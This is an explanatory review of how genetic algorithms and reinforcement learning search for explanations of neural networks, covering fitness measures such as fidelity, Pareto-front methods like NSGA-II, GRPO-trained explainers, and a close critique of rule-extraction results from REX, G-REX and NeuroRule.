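# Genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning in the search for explanations of neural networks

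## How a search for explanations works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a body of data. A trained network may predict very well even though its users don't know why a given input leads to a given output. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, but nobody can make sense of a list of thousands or billions of numbers. Researchers therefore look for a shorter substitute for all or part of the network, such as a set of if-then rules, a formula, a small group of the network's connections, or a paragraph of English.

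To search for an explanation of a neural network, a researcher defines a space of possible explanations and a way to score them, and a program tries candidates and works towards those that score well. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates and breed new ones from the better ones. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce explanations by rewarding it for good ones. For example, *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves sets of rules that each imitate a whole network, in this case a medical classifier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards to train a language model to describe another model's internal state in words.

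### The parts of a search

Every search for an explanation needs a target model, a space of candidates, a score and a search procedure. The target model is the trained network whose behaviour needs explaining. In an invented example, a bank's network takes an applicant's income, debts, savings and age as inputs and outputs "approve" or "refuse". The space of candidates might be all rule sets with conditions such as "income above 30,000", plus a default output for applicants whom no rule fits. The score is a number for each rule set, such as the share of ten test applicants for whom the rules and the network give the same output. The search procedure determines which rule set to try next, based on the earlier scores.

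A search can rarely test every candidate explanation. A network with 100 components, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of components, or about 10³⁰. The search can also find only explanations within the space chosen for it. If a network adds up forty small influences, no set of three short rules describes it properly, but a search over short rule sets will still return the best one it finds, and that rule set will look just like a good explanation. A low score is the only sign that it isn't, and only if the score measures the right thing.

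### What the score measures

Fidelity is how often predictions made from the explanation match the target model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. Accuracy is how often the predictions match the true answers in the data. Suppose the bank's network judges 8 of the ten applicants correctly and a rule set agrees with the network on 9. The rule set's fidelity is 0.9. Its accuracy is 0.7 if the network was right about the applicant on whom they disagree, and 0.9 if the network was wrong. In the second case, the rules are more accurate than the network because they fail to copy one of its mistakes. That may be useful to the bank, but it is not evidence about the network.

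Authors do not always distinguish fidelity from accuracy. Johansson, König and Niklasson list them as separate criteria in *The Truth is in There*, but Kodavanti and colleagues use "accuracy" for both matches with the network, which they count in the fitness, and matches with the true labels, which they count in the results.

A rule set makes predictions by itself, but a person or a second model has to read an English explanation and predict from it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) judges explanations this way, and gives the example of a language model that claims to refuse a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy would be a poor one, but if the claim is correct, it is a useful explanation because a reader can use it to predict where the model will refuse too much and where too little. Malladi and Srivastava, in *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness*,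 use "faithfulness" for roughly this ability to predict observable behaviour, which is closer to fidelity.

In the stricter sense, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it names what causes the output. Suppose that nearly all applicants with high incomes also have high savings, and that the bank's network uses only savings. A rule about income could then agree with the network on all ten applicants and still be wrong about the cause. Testing more applicants of the same sort will not expose the error, but we can expose it with an intervention that raises an applicant's income, holds savings fixed, and checks whether the network's answer changes.

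Researchers run the same kind of test inside a network. A circuit is a small part of the network's computation graph that is enough to produce a given behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, counts a circuit as faithful if it still reproduces the behaviour after the experimenter ablates every component outside it, replacing each component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) add two conditions. Ablating only the circuit should destroy the behaviour (completeness), and ablating any single component of the circuit should damage the behaviour (minimality). They also point out that replacing outputs with an average and replacing them with values from altered inputs often give conflicting results. A circuit's faithfulness score therefore depends on the ablation method, and a circuit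 that passes under one method may fail under the other.

These methods explain only the network, not the phenomenon it models. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that a network may match a phenomenon's outcomes, and an explanation may match the network, even if the network works differently from the phenomenon. For example, a faithful explanation of a network that predicts heart disease is still only a hypothesis about the heart.

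Size is the easiest score to compute. It can be the number of conditions in a rule set, components in a circuit, or words in a text. It is an imperfect proxy for readability, since a single condition on an obscure ratio can be harder to understand than four conditions on familiar features.

Explanations can also be scored by reconstruction. An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. If a text describes an activation well, a second model should be able to rebuild the numbers from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this by the fraction of variance explained. They divide the average squared error of the rebuilt activations by the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 0 means the rebuilt activations are no better than that guess, and 1 means they are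 perfect. The score does not measure whether the sentences in the text are true or how the target model behaves.

### Why there is often no gradient to follow

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the training procedure calculates which way a tiny change would lower the error, then takes a small step in that direction. This requires an error that changes smoothly with the weights. A rule set's agreement with the network does not change smoothly. Unless an applicant's income lies in between, moving the threshold in "income above 30,000" to 30,001 changes none of the ten answers, so the slope is zero. When the threshold does pass an applicant, the agreement jumps by a tenth. There is also no intermediate rule between one with two conditions and one with three.

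Subgraphs raise the same difficulty. van Breda and Acar give each component of their network a number between 0 and 1 and drop the component when its number exceeds 0.5, so a move from 0.60 to 0.61 changes neither the circuit nor its performance. Sentences raise it too, because a language model writes them by sampling. The model computes smooth probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one), but it then picks a single token, and a finished sentence is a string of such picks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can train the model that reads the finished text by ordinary gradient descent, but they need reinforcement learning for the model that writes it.

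Smoothing sometimes gets around this problem. For example, a program can let a component be 60 per cent present during the search. But a useful explanation needs each component to be either in the circuit or out of it, and rounding at the end may change the score. Genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning don't need smoothing, because they work from the scores of complete candidates and don't use the slope of the score.

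### Genetic algorithms and genetic programming

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidates, usually random ones, such as 100 random rule sets for the bank's network. The program runs each rule set on the test applicants and records its fitness, the number used to rank candidates. It then selects parents. In tournament selection, a common method, the program draws two or more rule sets at random and the fittest becomes a parent. A weak candidate can still occasionally become a parent if the others drawn are weaker.

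Crossover combines two parent rule sets. One might contain the rules "approve if income is above 30,000" and "refuse if debts are above 20,000", and the other "refuse if age is below 21" and "approve if savings are above 5,000". The program cuts each list at a random point and joins the top of one to the bottom of the other, so the child might get the income rule and the savings rule. Mutation then makes a small random change, such as shifting a threshold, turning "above" into "below", or adding or deleting a condition. The program scores the children, selects parents for the next generation, and repeats the cycle. Kodavanti and colleagues ran it for 200 generations with 100 rule sets in each, or about 20,000 scorings.

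Crossover helps when the rules in a good rule set are useful separately. When rules work only in combination, crossover mostly breaks up the combinations, and the search has to rely on mutation. Shankar and Cohen (2026), in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, credit the population with a broad exploration that helps to avoid local minima, where no small change improves a candidate although much better ones exist elsewhere. This exploration offers no guarantee, and two runs from different random starts can end with different rule sets of equal fitness. Fitness then gives no reason to prefer either one as the description of the network.

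Genetic programming applies the same cycle to candidates that are small programs or formulas, which the computer stores as trees. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. The researcher supplies a function set, which contains the operations allowed at the branching points, and a terminal set, which contains the inputs and constants allowed at the tips. Together, these sets determine what an explanation can express. Johansson and colleagues used their method, G-REX, to extract rules from networks that predicted how well people remembered car advertising. Comparisons and an if-statement gave them trees with numerical outputs, while comparisons with AND and OR gave them true-or-false rules. With the modifiers "very" and "rather" in the function set, they got a rule that predicts a good week if television spending is rather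 high and the previous effect is very high. In each case, fitness was fidelity to the opaque model minus a penalty for length. Without such a penalty, trees tend to grow because a useless branch doesn't lower a tree's fitness.

### When fidelity and size conflict

A length penalty lowers a rule set's fitness for each condition it contains, and someone has to choose by how much. Suppose the search for rules about the bank's network has found three rule sets, and fitness is the share of cases on which a rule set agrees with the network, minus w times its number of conditions.

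| Rule set | Agrees with the network on | Conditions | Fitness at w = 0.01 | Fitness at w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

A wins at w = 0.01 and B at w = 0.05, and the two tie at 0.02. The network and the applicants are the same throughout, so the choice of explanation depends on the weight. Srinivas and Deb (1994) note that the solution to a weighted sum generally depends largely on the weights. Published searches use such weights too. van Breda and Acar minimise the number of components in a circuit plus 100 times any shortfall from a required level of performance, so a shortfall of 0.01 adds as much to the total as one extra component.

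C cannot score best under any positive penalty on conditions, because B agrees with the network equally often and has fewer conditions. B dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. A search can aim to find the whole front and leave the choice of penalty until later.

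Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002) introduced NSGA-II for this purpose in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*. It replaces the single fitness number with a rank, assigned by non-dominated sorting. For each candidate, the program counts how many others dominate it. Those with a count of zero form the first front. The program sets them aside and lowers the counts of the candidates they dominated. Those now at zero form the second front, and the program repeats the process until it has sorted the whole population. A and B are in the first front, and C is in the second.

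In each generation, the program pools the N parents with their N children, sorts all 2N candidates into fronts, and fills the N places in the next generation front by front. Because parents compete with children, a good parent can survive even if its children are worse. When a front has more members than there are places left, the program keeps those with the largest crowding distances. To calculate these distances, it sorts the front along one objective and divides the gap between each candidate's two neighbours by the full range. It does the same for the other objective and adds the results. The candidates at the two ends get an infinite distance, so the program selects them first.

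Two more rule sets join A and B in this example. One has no conditions, always gives the default answer and agrees with the network on 6 applicants. The other has 20 conditions and agrees on all 10. All four are on the front. B's neighbours differ in agreement by 3 out of a range of 4 and in conditions by 6 out of a range of 20, which gives 0.75 + 0.30 = 1.05. For A the sum is 0.50 + 0.95 = 1.45. With three places left, NSGA-II keeps the two extremes and A. It drops B because B is in a more crowded part of the front and the algorithm is designed to spread its candidates out. B is no worse an explanation than A. The empty rule set also survives, because no rule set with more conditions can dominate it.

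A person still has to choose a solution from the Pareto front. Shankar and Cohen use NSGA-II to design readable models rather than to explain existing ones. From each run, they report the model with the lowest error, the simplest model, and a compromise at the bend of the front.

### Reinforcement learning

A genetic algorithm finds explanations for one problem and has to be run again for a new one. Reinforcement learning is more often used to train an explainer, a model that can then write explanations for inputs it was not trained on. The explainer is a policy, which means that it assigns a probability to every text it could write for a given input. It samples one of these texts, a scorer returns a reward, and training makes high-reward texts more likely.

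Reinforcement learning can train the explainer without a gradient through the text. If the explainer produces a text z with probability π(z), and z earns reward r(z), the expected reward is the sum of π(z)·r(z) over all texts. Only π depends on the explainer's weights, and the gradient of π(z) equals π(z) times the gradient of log π(z). The gradient of the expected reward, called the policy gradient, is therefore the average of r(z) times the gradient of log π(z) over texts sampled from the explainer. We can compute the gradient of log π(z) because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words. The reward enters only as a number, so the scorer can be a program, an experiment on the target model or another language model.

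The estimate is noisy. If all rewards are negative, as they are when the reward is minus an error, each sample pushes down the probability of its text, even for the best text, and the estimate is correct only on average over many samples. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards removes much of the noise. Older methods train a second network of similar size to predict the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics problems, computes it from the samples instead. The explainer writes several texts for the same input, and each text's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

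Suppose four texts receive rewards of −0.5, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.3. The mean is −0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the fourth text more likely and the first less likely, while the middle two contribute nothing to the reward-based update. The fourth text has a negative reward and may be a poor explanation, but training favors it because its reward is the highest in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so rewards of −0.41, −0.40, −0.40 and −0.39 would give the same advantages. If all four texts are equally bad, their advantages are zero and the explainer learns nothing from their rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, for this reason, GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt.

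*FIPO* (2026) points out that every word of a text receives the same advantage, whatever that word contributed to the result. If an explanation contains four true claims and one false one and still scores above its group's average, training reinforces the false claim along with the true ones. Over many samples, the false claim should become less common if explanations without it score higher. If leaving it out makes no difference to the score, the reward does not discourage it.

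A reward for reconstruction or prediction also lets the explainer drift into strings of words that are useful to the scorer but not to a human reader. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which penalizes the explainer for moving its word probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the explainer as it was before reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeekMath* the penalty for a sampled word is u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability for the word divided by the trained model's. It is zero when the two agree, about 0.19 when the trained model has doubled the probability and about 1.4 when it has raised it tenfold. A coefficient, 0.04 in that work, sets the penalty's weight relative to the advantages. The penalty helps to keep the text close to ordinary English but does not make it true, since a reference model can give a false sentence as high a probability as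 a true one.

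## Rule sets evolved to imitate a whole network

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the extraction of rules from neural networks to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine to explain the conclusions of a simple network. Some later researchers write rules for each unit (a node that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result) and combine them into rules for the whole network. Johansson and colleagues point out that this soon becomes impossible, because a rule for a unit with n inputs that can each take k values may have to cover kⁿ input patterns. Ten inputs with three values each give 59,049 patterns.

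Other researchers treat the network as a black box. Their programs feed it inputs, record its outputs and look for rules that give the same outputs. Genetic algorithms suit this second approach because they can score a candidate set of rules using only the network's outputs, whatever the network's size or design.

### Fuzzy rules and Pareto fronts

*Extraction of Fuzzy Rules from Trained Neural Network Using Evolutionary Algorithm* (Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak, 2003) presented REX, which evolves fuzzy rules, whose conditions hold to some degree between 0 and 1. For one network, which sorted iris flowers into three species, the search settled on three fuzzy sets for petal length, with centres at 2.5, 2.6 and 6.8 cm. A flower belongs fully to a set at its centre, and its membership falls linearly to zero at the next centre. A 4 cm petal belongs to the second set to degree 0.67 and to the third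 to degree 0.33. A rule is as strong as its weakest condition, and the strongest rule decides the species. REX evolves the centres along with the rules, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a long petal.

Each REX candidate can hold up to 20 rules, and every rule, condition and fuzzy set has a flag that lets mutation switch it off and later restore it. The main term of the fitness is the number of cases on which the rules match the network, divided by the number of mismatches, or doubled if there are none. A similar term penalises cases that no rule fits, and two more terms favour fewer conditions and fewer fuzzy sets. With 100 cases, removing the last mismatch raises the main term from 99 to 200, while going from 11 mismatches to 10 raises it only from 8.1 to 9. The pressure to copy the network exactly is therefore weak until few mismatches remain.

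The rules matched the network on 58 of 61 iris flowers held back from the search. For a network that classified wines from 13 measurements, four rules achieved 91 per cent fidelity. In the hardest test, on Wisconsin breast cancer data with 569 cases and 30 inputs, three rules matched the network on 96 per cent of cases. Markowska-Kaczmar and Trelak describe no held-out cases for that figure, so it may partly reflect cases the search had already used. They did not want the rules to replace the network, which they considered faster and more accurate.

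REX adds its terms into one fitness number, so a user who wants shorter rules has to change the coefficients and run it again. Markowska-Kaczmar and Mularczyk (2006), in *Rule extraction from a neural network by hierarchical multiobjective genetic algorithm*, avoided this with a two-stage search. The first stage evolves single rules, with a separate population for each class. When a population stops improving, the program stores its best rule, removes the cases that the rule covers and starts again on the rest. The second stage starts with copies of the full set of stored rules, switches rules and conditions on and off, and adjusts thresholds. It scores each rule set on coverage, error and complexity (the number of active rules plus the number of active conditions) and returns those that no other set dominates.

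For the iris network, one of these sets had three rules and four conditions, and covered 143 of the 150 flowers without error. Another had five rules and eight conditions, and covered 148 flowers with two errors. The user can see how the extra rules affect coverage and errors, but the counts include every flower, with none held out for testing.

On LED-24, a benchmark with ten classes and 2 per cent noise, the search needed over 60 rules to fit all 1,000 cases when it used the original labels, but only 23 when it used the network's outputs. Markowska-Kaczmar and Mularczyk infer that the network had filtered out some of the noise. If so, the rules show that the network computes a simpler function than the data would suggest. Their figures call for some caution, because the tables for the network's outputs and for the original labels contain identical scores on all three data sets that they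 share, while the text gives two different scores, 96 and 92 per cent, for ten rules on LED-24.

### G-REX and brevity

Johansson and colleagues used G-REX on networks that predicted the effect of car advertising. G-REX evolves trees, scoring each by its fidelity to the network minus a penalty for length. In its fuzzy rules, "very" squares a degree of membership and "rather" takes its square root, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 with "very" and 0.71 with "rather".

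The data covered four car brands, with 100 weeks for training and 50 for testing. In the classification task, a model predicted whether, four weeks later, the share of interviewees who remembered a brand would be above a level exceeded in a third of the training weeks. The target model was the average of eleven small networks. When only the brand a person named first counted, the networks were right in 82 per cent of test weeks on average and the extracted rules in 85 per cent. C5.0, a standard program that builds decision trees directly from the data, reached 62 per cent. Johansson and colleagues also ran G-REX on a boosted collection of decision trees that scored 67 per cent, and the rules extracted from it scored 68 per cent. The rules were more accurate when the target model was more accurate, which is some evidence that they copied it.

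Johansson and colleagues did not report fidelity, though the fitness was based on it. Because the rules performed much like the networks, they presumed that G-REX had found the general relationship that the networks represent. But similar accuracy does not imply agreement. For Volvo, the networks and the rules each scored 92 per cent, which is four wrong weeks out of 50. They could have agreed in every week, if they were wrong in the same four, or disagreed in as many as eight. For Hyundai, the networks scored 74 per cent and the rules 94, so the rules were right where the networks were wrong in at least ten of the 50 weeks, and fidelity cannot have exceeded 80 per cent.

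The length penalty also has a weakness, because it grows with every element of a tree, even those in a branch that only a few rare cases reach. König, Johansson and Niklasson (2008), in *Using Genetic Programming to Increase Rule Quality*, proposed measuring brevity instead, which they define as the average number of tests a case goes through before it gets its answer. Lower values are better. In their example, 59 cases get an answer after a tree's first test and the other 18 need a second. The brevity is (59 × 1 + 18 × 2) / 77, or about 1.23 (they print 1.1234). A tree can keep a long branch for rare cases and still have low brevity, as long as it answers typical cases after few tests.

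König and colleagues tried this on 13 public data sets, with 1,000 trees per generation and 100 generations. Average brevity improved from 5.02 with the old fitness function to 1.86 with the new one, while accuracy fell from 0.811 to 0.801, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, they evolved the trees to match the true labels, without using a neural network, so the experiment shows how the fitness function affects rules but not how well such short rules would imitate a network.

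It also shows that a search that rewards brevity can produce trees that are almost as accurate as longer ones but barely distinguish between the two classes. On one set of credit data, the brief trees used 1.06 tests per case and were right 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent for the longer trees. But their area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.534, and guessing gives 0.5.

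### The fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Researchers commonly judged extracted rules by their fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency, and were supposed to pursue all four. Rules are consistent if repeated extractions classify the same cases in the same way. Zhou examined these criteria and argued that fidelity and accuracy can be incompatible.

When the network gets a test case wrong, a rule set must lose either fidelity or accuracy on that case, because it cannot both copy the network and give the correct answer. A rule set with perfect fidelity would reproduce all the network's errors and so have the same accuracy as the network.

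When there are only two classes, the same reasoning limits fidelity even if nobody has measured it, because the rules and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If the network errs on a share e of cases, the rules on a share r, and both on a share b, they disagree on a share e + r − 2b. Since b can range from zero to the smaller of e and r, the disagreement is at least the difference between e and r and at most their sum (if the sum is below 1).

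Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce an accurate and readable classifier, and fidelity to the network is irrelevant. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand the trained network, so the accuracy of the rules is irrelevant. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable for this second goal, because they cannot show how the network actually works. Several research groups had by then found that their rules generalised better than the networks behind them, and had counted this as a success. By Zhou's distinction, the Hyundai rules are a good classifier, but it is doubtful that they explain the network.

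### How NeuroRule works

NeuroRule, the method of Kodavanti and colleagues, grew out of EVOTER, a system that was meant to make explanation unnecessary. EVOTER (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) evolves rule sets directly from data, for use in place of a black-box model. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, its rule sets averaged five conditions and an accuracy of 0.98. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, reached 0.99 with about 2,000 decision points. Shahrzad and colleagues also suggested evolving "rule-set twins" of existing black-box models, which NeuroRule does for small neural networks.

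A NeuroRule condition compares a feature with a constant or with another feature. Features can have a coefficient and an exponent, so one condition can describe a curve. EVOTER, for example, learned to balance a pole on a moving cart with a single condition. The rule pushes the cart left if 0.11 times the cube of the cart's velocity is less than 0.87 times the pole's angle, and otherwise pushes it right. A decision tree can only approximate that boundary in steps, using separate thresholds.

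The same freedom can make a condition hard to read. For example, the condition 0.46 × smoking ≤ 0.50 × diabetes recurs in EVOTER's rules for heart-failure patients. If both features are coded 0 or 1, it fails only for smokers without diabetes, but a reader has to try all four combinations to see this. It still counts as one condition, the same as "age above 65".

Each rule joins its conditions with AND and ends in a class with a coefficient. For each patient, the program finds every rule whose conditions hold, adds up the coefficients for each class and outputs the class with the larger total. Suppose three rules hold, one for "malignant" with coefficient 0.6 and two for "benign" with 0.4 and 0.3. The output is "benign", by 0.7 to 0.6, although the largest single coefficient belongs to "malignant". To explain an output, a reader therefore has to look at all the rules that hold. If none holds,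 a default rule supplies the class. Evolution often makes the most common class the default and then adds rules for the exceptions.

The program picks one of three kinds of crossover at random. Single-point crossover cuts and joins two rule lists, as in the bank example. Uniform crossover chooses between the parents' rules at each position in the list. The third kind merges the conditions of two rules for the same class, so that "malignant if the area is large" and "malignant if the texture is rough" could become one narrower rule that requires both. Mutation, which has a probability of 0.7, can make the usual changes to thresholds and conditions. It can also change a coefficient, add or remove whole rules, reorder them, or replace the default. The program rejects any mutation that creates a contradiction, such as an age below 20 and above 30, or a redundancy, such as an age below 20 and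 below 15.

For a rule set θ and N cases, the two fitness formulas are:

- f_acc(θ) = (1/N) × the number of cases on which the rule set's output equals the network's output
- f_con(θ) = −1 × the total number of conditions in all the rules of θ

The first formula measures fidelity, despite its name. One experiment used it as the only objective. Another used both formulas as objectives and searched for the Pareto front with NSGA-II.

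Their target networks had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, which makes about 1,500 weights with the 30 inputs of the Wisconsin breast cancer data. They also trained networks on a heart disease collection assembled from five sources and on diabetes indicators from a large American health survey. All results are averages of ten runs, each with 100 rule sets and 200 generations.

### Accuracy inside and outside the training range

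Kodavanti and colleagues tested how well the rules worked on unusual patients. They separated patients whose continuous measurements all lay in the middle of the distribution from patients with extreme values. They trained the network only on the middle group, holding back some of its cases for testing. They did this with the middle 80, 90 and 95 per cent of the data. As a baseline, they ran EVOTER on the true labels with the same evolutionary settings. The table shows the share of test cases that each model classified correctly.

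| Data and split | Network, inside | EVOTER, inside | NeuroRule, inside | Network, outside | EVOTER, outside | NeuroRule, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.759 | 0.892 | 0.909 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 0.979 | 0.919 | 0.938 | 0.887 | 0.908 | 0.938 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 0.888 | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.777 | 0.842 | 0.829 |
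| Heart disease, 90% | 0.880 | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.744 | 0.815 | 0.844 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 0.902 | 0.891 | 0.886 | 0.719 | 0.832 | 0.857 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 0.749 | 0.727 | 0.720 | 0.692 | 0.679 | 0.700 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 0.726 | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.706 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.717 | 0.705 | 0.708 |

The network beat NeuroRule in eight of the nine comparisons inside the training range, usually by a few percentage points, but NeuroRule beat the network in seven outside it. The clearest exception is breast cancer at the 95 per cent split, where the network scored 0.987 outside the range. At that split, only about 28 of the 569 cases can lie outside the range, so a single case changes the score by more than three points.

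NeuroRule also beat EVOTER in seven comparisons inside the range and eight outside. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute this to noise. A patient's true label may be an exception to the general pattern, and a search on true labels can waste rules on such exceptions. A trained network smooths many of them away, so its outputs are easier to describe. The LED-24 result, where the network's outputs took 23 rules and the raw labels more than 60, fits this explanation. But NeuroRule's gains over EVOTER are small, mostly between half a point and three points, and on the diabetes data they come from models that are wrong on more than a quarter of cases.

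### What the conciseness objective changes

Rule sets evolved for fidelity alone are far too long to serve as explanations. For the heart disease network at the 80 per cent split, they averaged 132 conditions. Adding the second objective reduced the average to 7 and produced similarly large reductions for the other two networks at that split.

| Data, 80% split | Conditions, fidelity only | Conditions, both objectives | Accuracy inside, fidelity only / both | Accuracy outside, fidelity only / both |
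|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 1.5 | 0.947 / 0.947 | 0.909 / 0.925 |
| Heart disease | 132.4 | 7.0 | 0.900 / 0.893 | 0.829 / 0.848 |
| Diabetes | 102.9 | 5.8 | 0.720 / 0.724 | 0.700 / 0.698 |

So most of the conditions in the longer rule sets did not improve accuracy. Such redundancy is common in evolved rules. Shahrzad and colleagues found it in EVOTER and suggested that redundant conditions protect a rule set from damage by mutation and crossover. In their heart-failure example, they could remove 18 of 47 rules because those rules applied to none of the 300 patients. An explicit penalty for each condition removes redundancy during the search.

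Kodavanti and colleagues report that the concise rule sets generally performed better than the long ones. Their tables support this for EVOTER, whose accuracy outside the range rose in all nine comparisons when they added conciseness as an objective. But NeuroRule's concise rule sets did better in only eight of 18 comparisons, inside and outside the range, and worse in nine, with one tie. Perhaps conciseness helps NeuroRule less because its rules learn from a network's smoothed outputs and so pick up less noise. The paper also states that NeuroRule's condition counts are consistently lower than EVOTER's, but with both objectives NeuroRule's counts are higher in three of the nine cases. For diabetes at the 90 per cent split, NeuroRule averages 13.9 conditions and EVOTER 7.5.

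NSGA-II returns a whole front of rule sets, and from each run they reported the one with the highest in-range accuracy, which they define as accuracy on withheld test cases. If they used that definition when choosing, the in-range results are somewhat inflated, because the same cases were used for choosing and for testing. The choice also favours rules that fit the patient data over rules that copy the network.

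An average of 1.5 conditions means that some of the ten breast cancer rule sets had only one condition and a default. Such a rule set splits the patients once and assigns a class to each side. It gets about 95 per cent of ordinary cases right because the two kinds of tumour are easy to separate in this data. It can correctly predict most outputs of a network with 1,500 weights and still omit nearly everything the network does in borderline cases.

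### Rules from random inputs

Sometimes only the network is available, because the data are private or lost. For such cases, Kodavanti and colleagues generated as many artificial patients as there had been real ones, drawing each feature at random between its lowest and highest values in the original data. They then recorded the network's output for each artificial patient and evolved rules to match those outputs, with fidelity as the only objective.

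On real patients these rules were less accurate than the rules evolved on real data, by 3.8 points on average inside the range and 2.3 outside. The largest drop was for breast cancer at the 95 per cent split, from 0.899 to 0.824 inside the range. For diabetes at the 80 per cent split, accuracy outside the range stayed at 0.700. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the losses to regions where the network had seen few or no patients and its outputs are unreliable. Some of the rules' conditions are used to copy the network there, which leaves fewer for the regions where real patients are.

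Kodavanti and colleagues present the lower accuracy as a drawback, and it is one for someone who wants a classifier. For someone who wants to understand the network, it could be a good sign, because rules that copy the network's bad behaviour in sparse regions describe the network more fully. However, random values can combine into patients who could not exist, and a clinic has little interest in how well the rules imitate the network on those patients. Comparing the network's outputs with those of each kind of rule set, on real and artificial patients, would have shown which kind imitates the network better and where, but Kodavanti and colleagues report only the accuracy on real patients.

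### Whether the rules explain the network

The search maximises fidelity in all three experiments, but Kodavanti and colleagues report no fidelity figure for held-out cases. They also print none of the rule sets they evolved, so a reader cannot judge whether the rules make medical sense. The sample rule in the paper comes from EVOTER. Without fidelity figures, a reader can only work out a possible range from the accuracies.

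Fidelity can be worked out exactly for one entry in the table. The network made no errors on ordinary breast cancer cases at the 80 per cent split, so the rules' accuracy of 0.947 is also their fidelity to the network, for both the long and the concise rule sets. This is good for a rule set with one or two conditions, and close to the 96 per cent that REX reached in 2003 with three rules on the same data, although the test cases differ.

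Outside the range at the same split, the network's error rate was 0.241 and the rules' was 0.091. With two classes, these error rates mean that the network and the rules disagreed on between 15 and 33 per cent of cases, so fidelity was between 0.67 and 0.85. For at least about 17 of the roughly 114 unusual patients, the rules were right and the network was wrong. A doctor who used the rules to predict the network's answers for such patients would miss these dangerous errors. The concise rule sets were slightly more accurate outside the range, at 0.925, so their fidelity there cannot exceed 0.834.

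For heart disease at the 95 per cent split, the network and the rules disagree on at least 14 per cent of cases outside the range. The diabetes scores are closer, at 0.692 for the network and 0.700 for the rules, but they are compatible with disagreement on anything from 1 to 61 per cent of cases. Similar accuracy is hardly any evidence that one model imitates the other when both are wrong on about 30 per cent of patients.

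Kodavanti and colleagues interpret the results outside the range differently. They argue that neural networks fit the training data closely but extrapolate badly, while a short rule set can't represent fine detail and so has to capture general principles, which still hold for unusual patients. They may well be right. But these are principles of the disease, and the network didn't follow them on these cases. To explain the network's errors, the rules would have had to reproduce them. The rules didn't do so, which isn't surprising, since the fitness function counted agreement with the network only on patients inside the range.

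EVOTER is a useful control because it did not use the network. At the 80 per cent split, it scored 0.892 on the unusual breast cancer cases, 13 points above the network, and NeuroRule scored less than two points higher than EVOTER. With the conciseness objective, EVOTER scored 0.922 and NeuroRule 0.925. Nearly all of the advantage over the network therefore comes from using short rules rather than from imitating the network. In Zhou's terms, the experiments are mostly evidence about extraction using neural networks, although the paper's title refers to making the networks themselves explainable.

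Even if fidelity were high, the rules might not use the same features as the network. Several of the 30 breast cancer features, such as radius, perimeter and area, rise and fall together, so a rule could use one where the network relies on another, as with income and savings in the bank example. Different runs may also produce rules that use different features. Shahrzad and colleagues checked this for EVOTER on one task, recognising human activities from motion sensors. On average, 88 per cent of the features it used were the same across ten runs, compared with 6 per cent expected by chance. Kodavanti and colleagues do not report this overlap for NeuroRule.

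A search on a different kind of model shows that these things can be reported. Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, evolved rules to explain predictions of bankruptcy among 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms. The model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They chose it because it predicted defaults better than the neural network they had tried. Only about 1.4 per cent of the yearly records precede a default, so rules that never predicted one would agree with most models on most records. To keep such rules from scoring well, they measured fidelity separately on the firms that the model flags and on those that it doesn't, then averaged the two, so that rules that never flag a firm would score 0.5.

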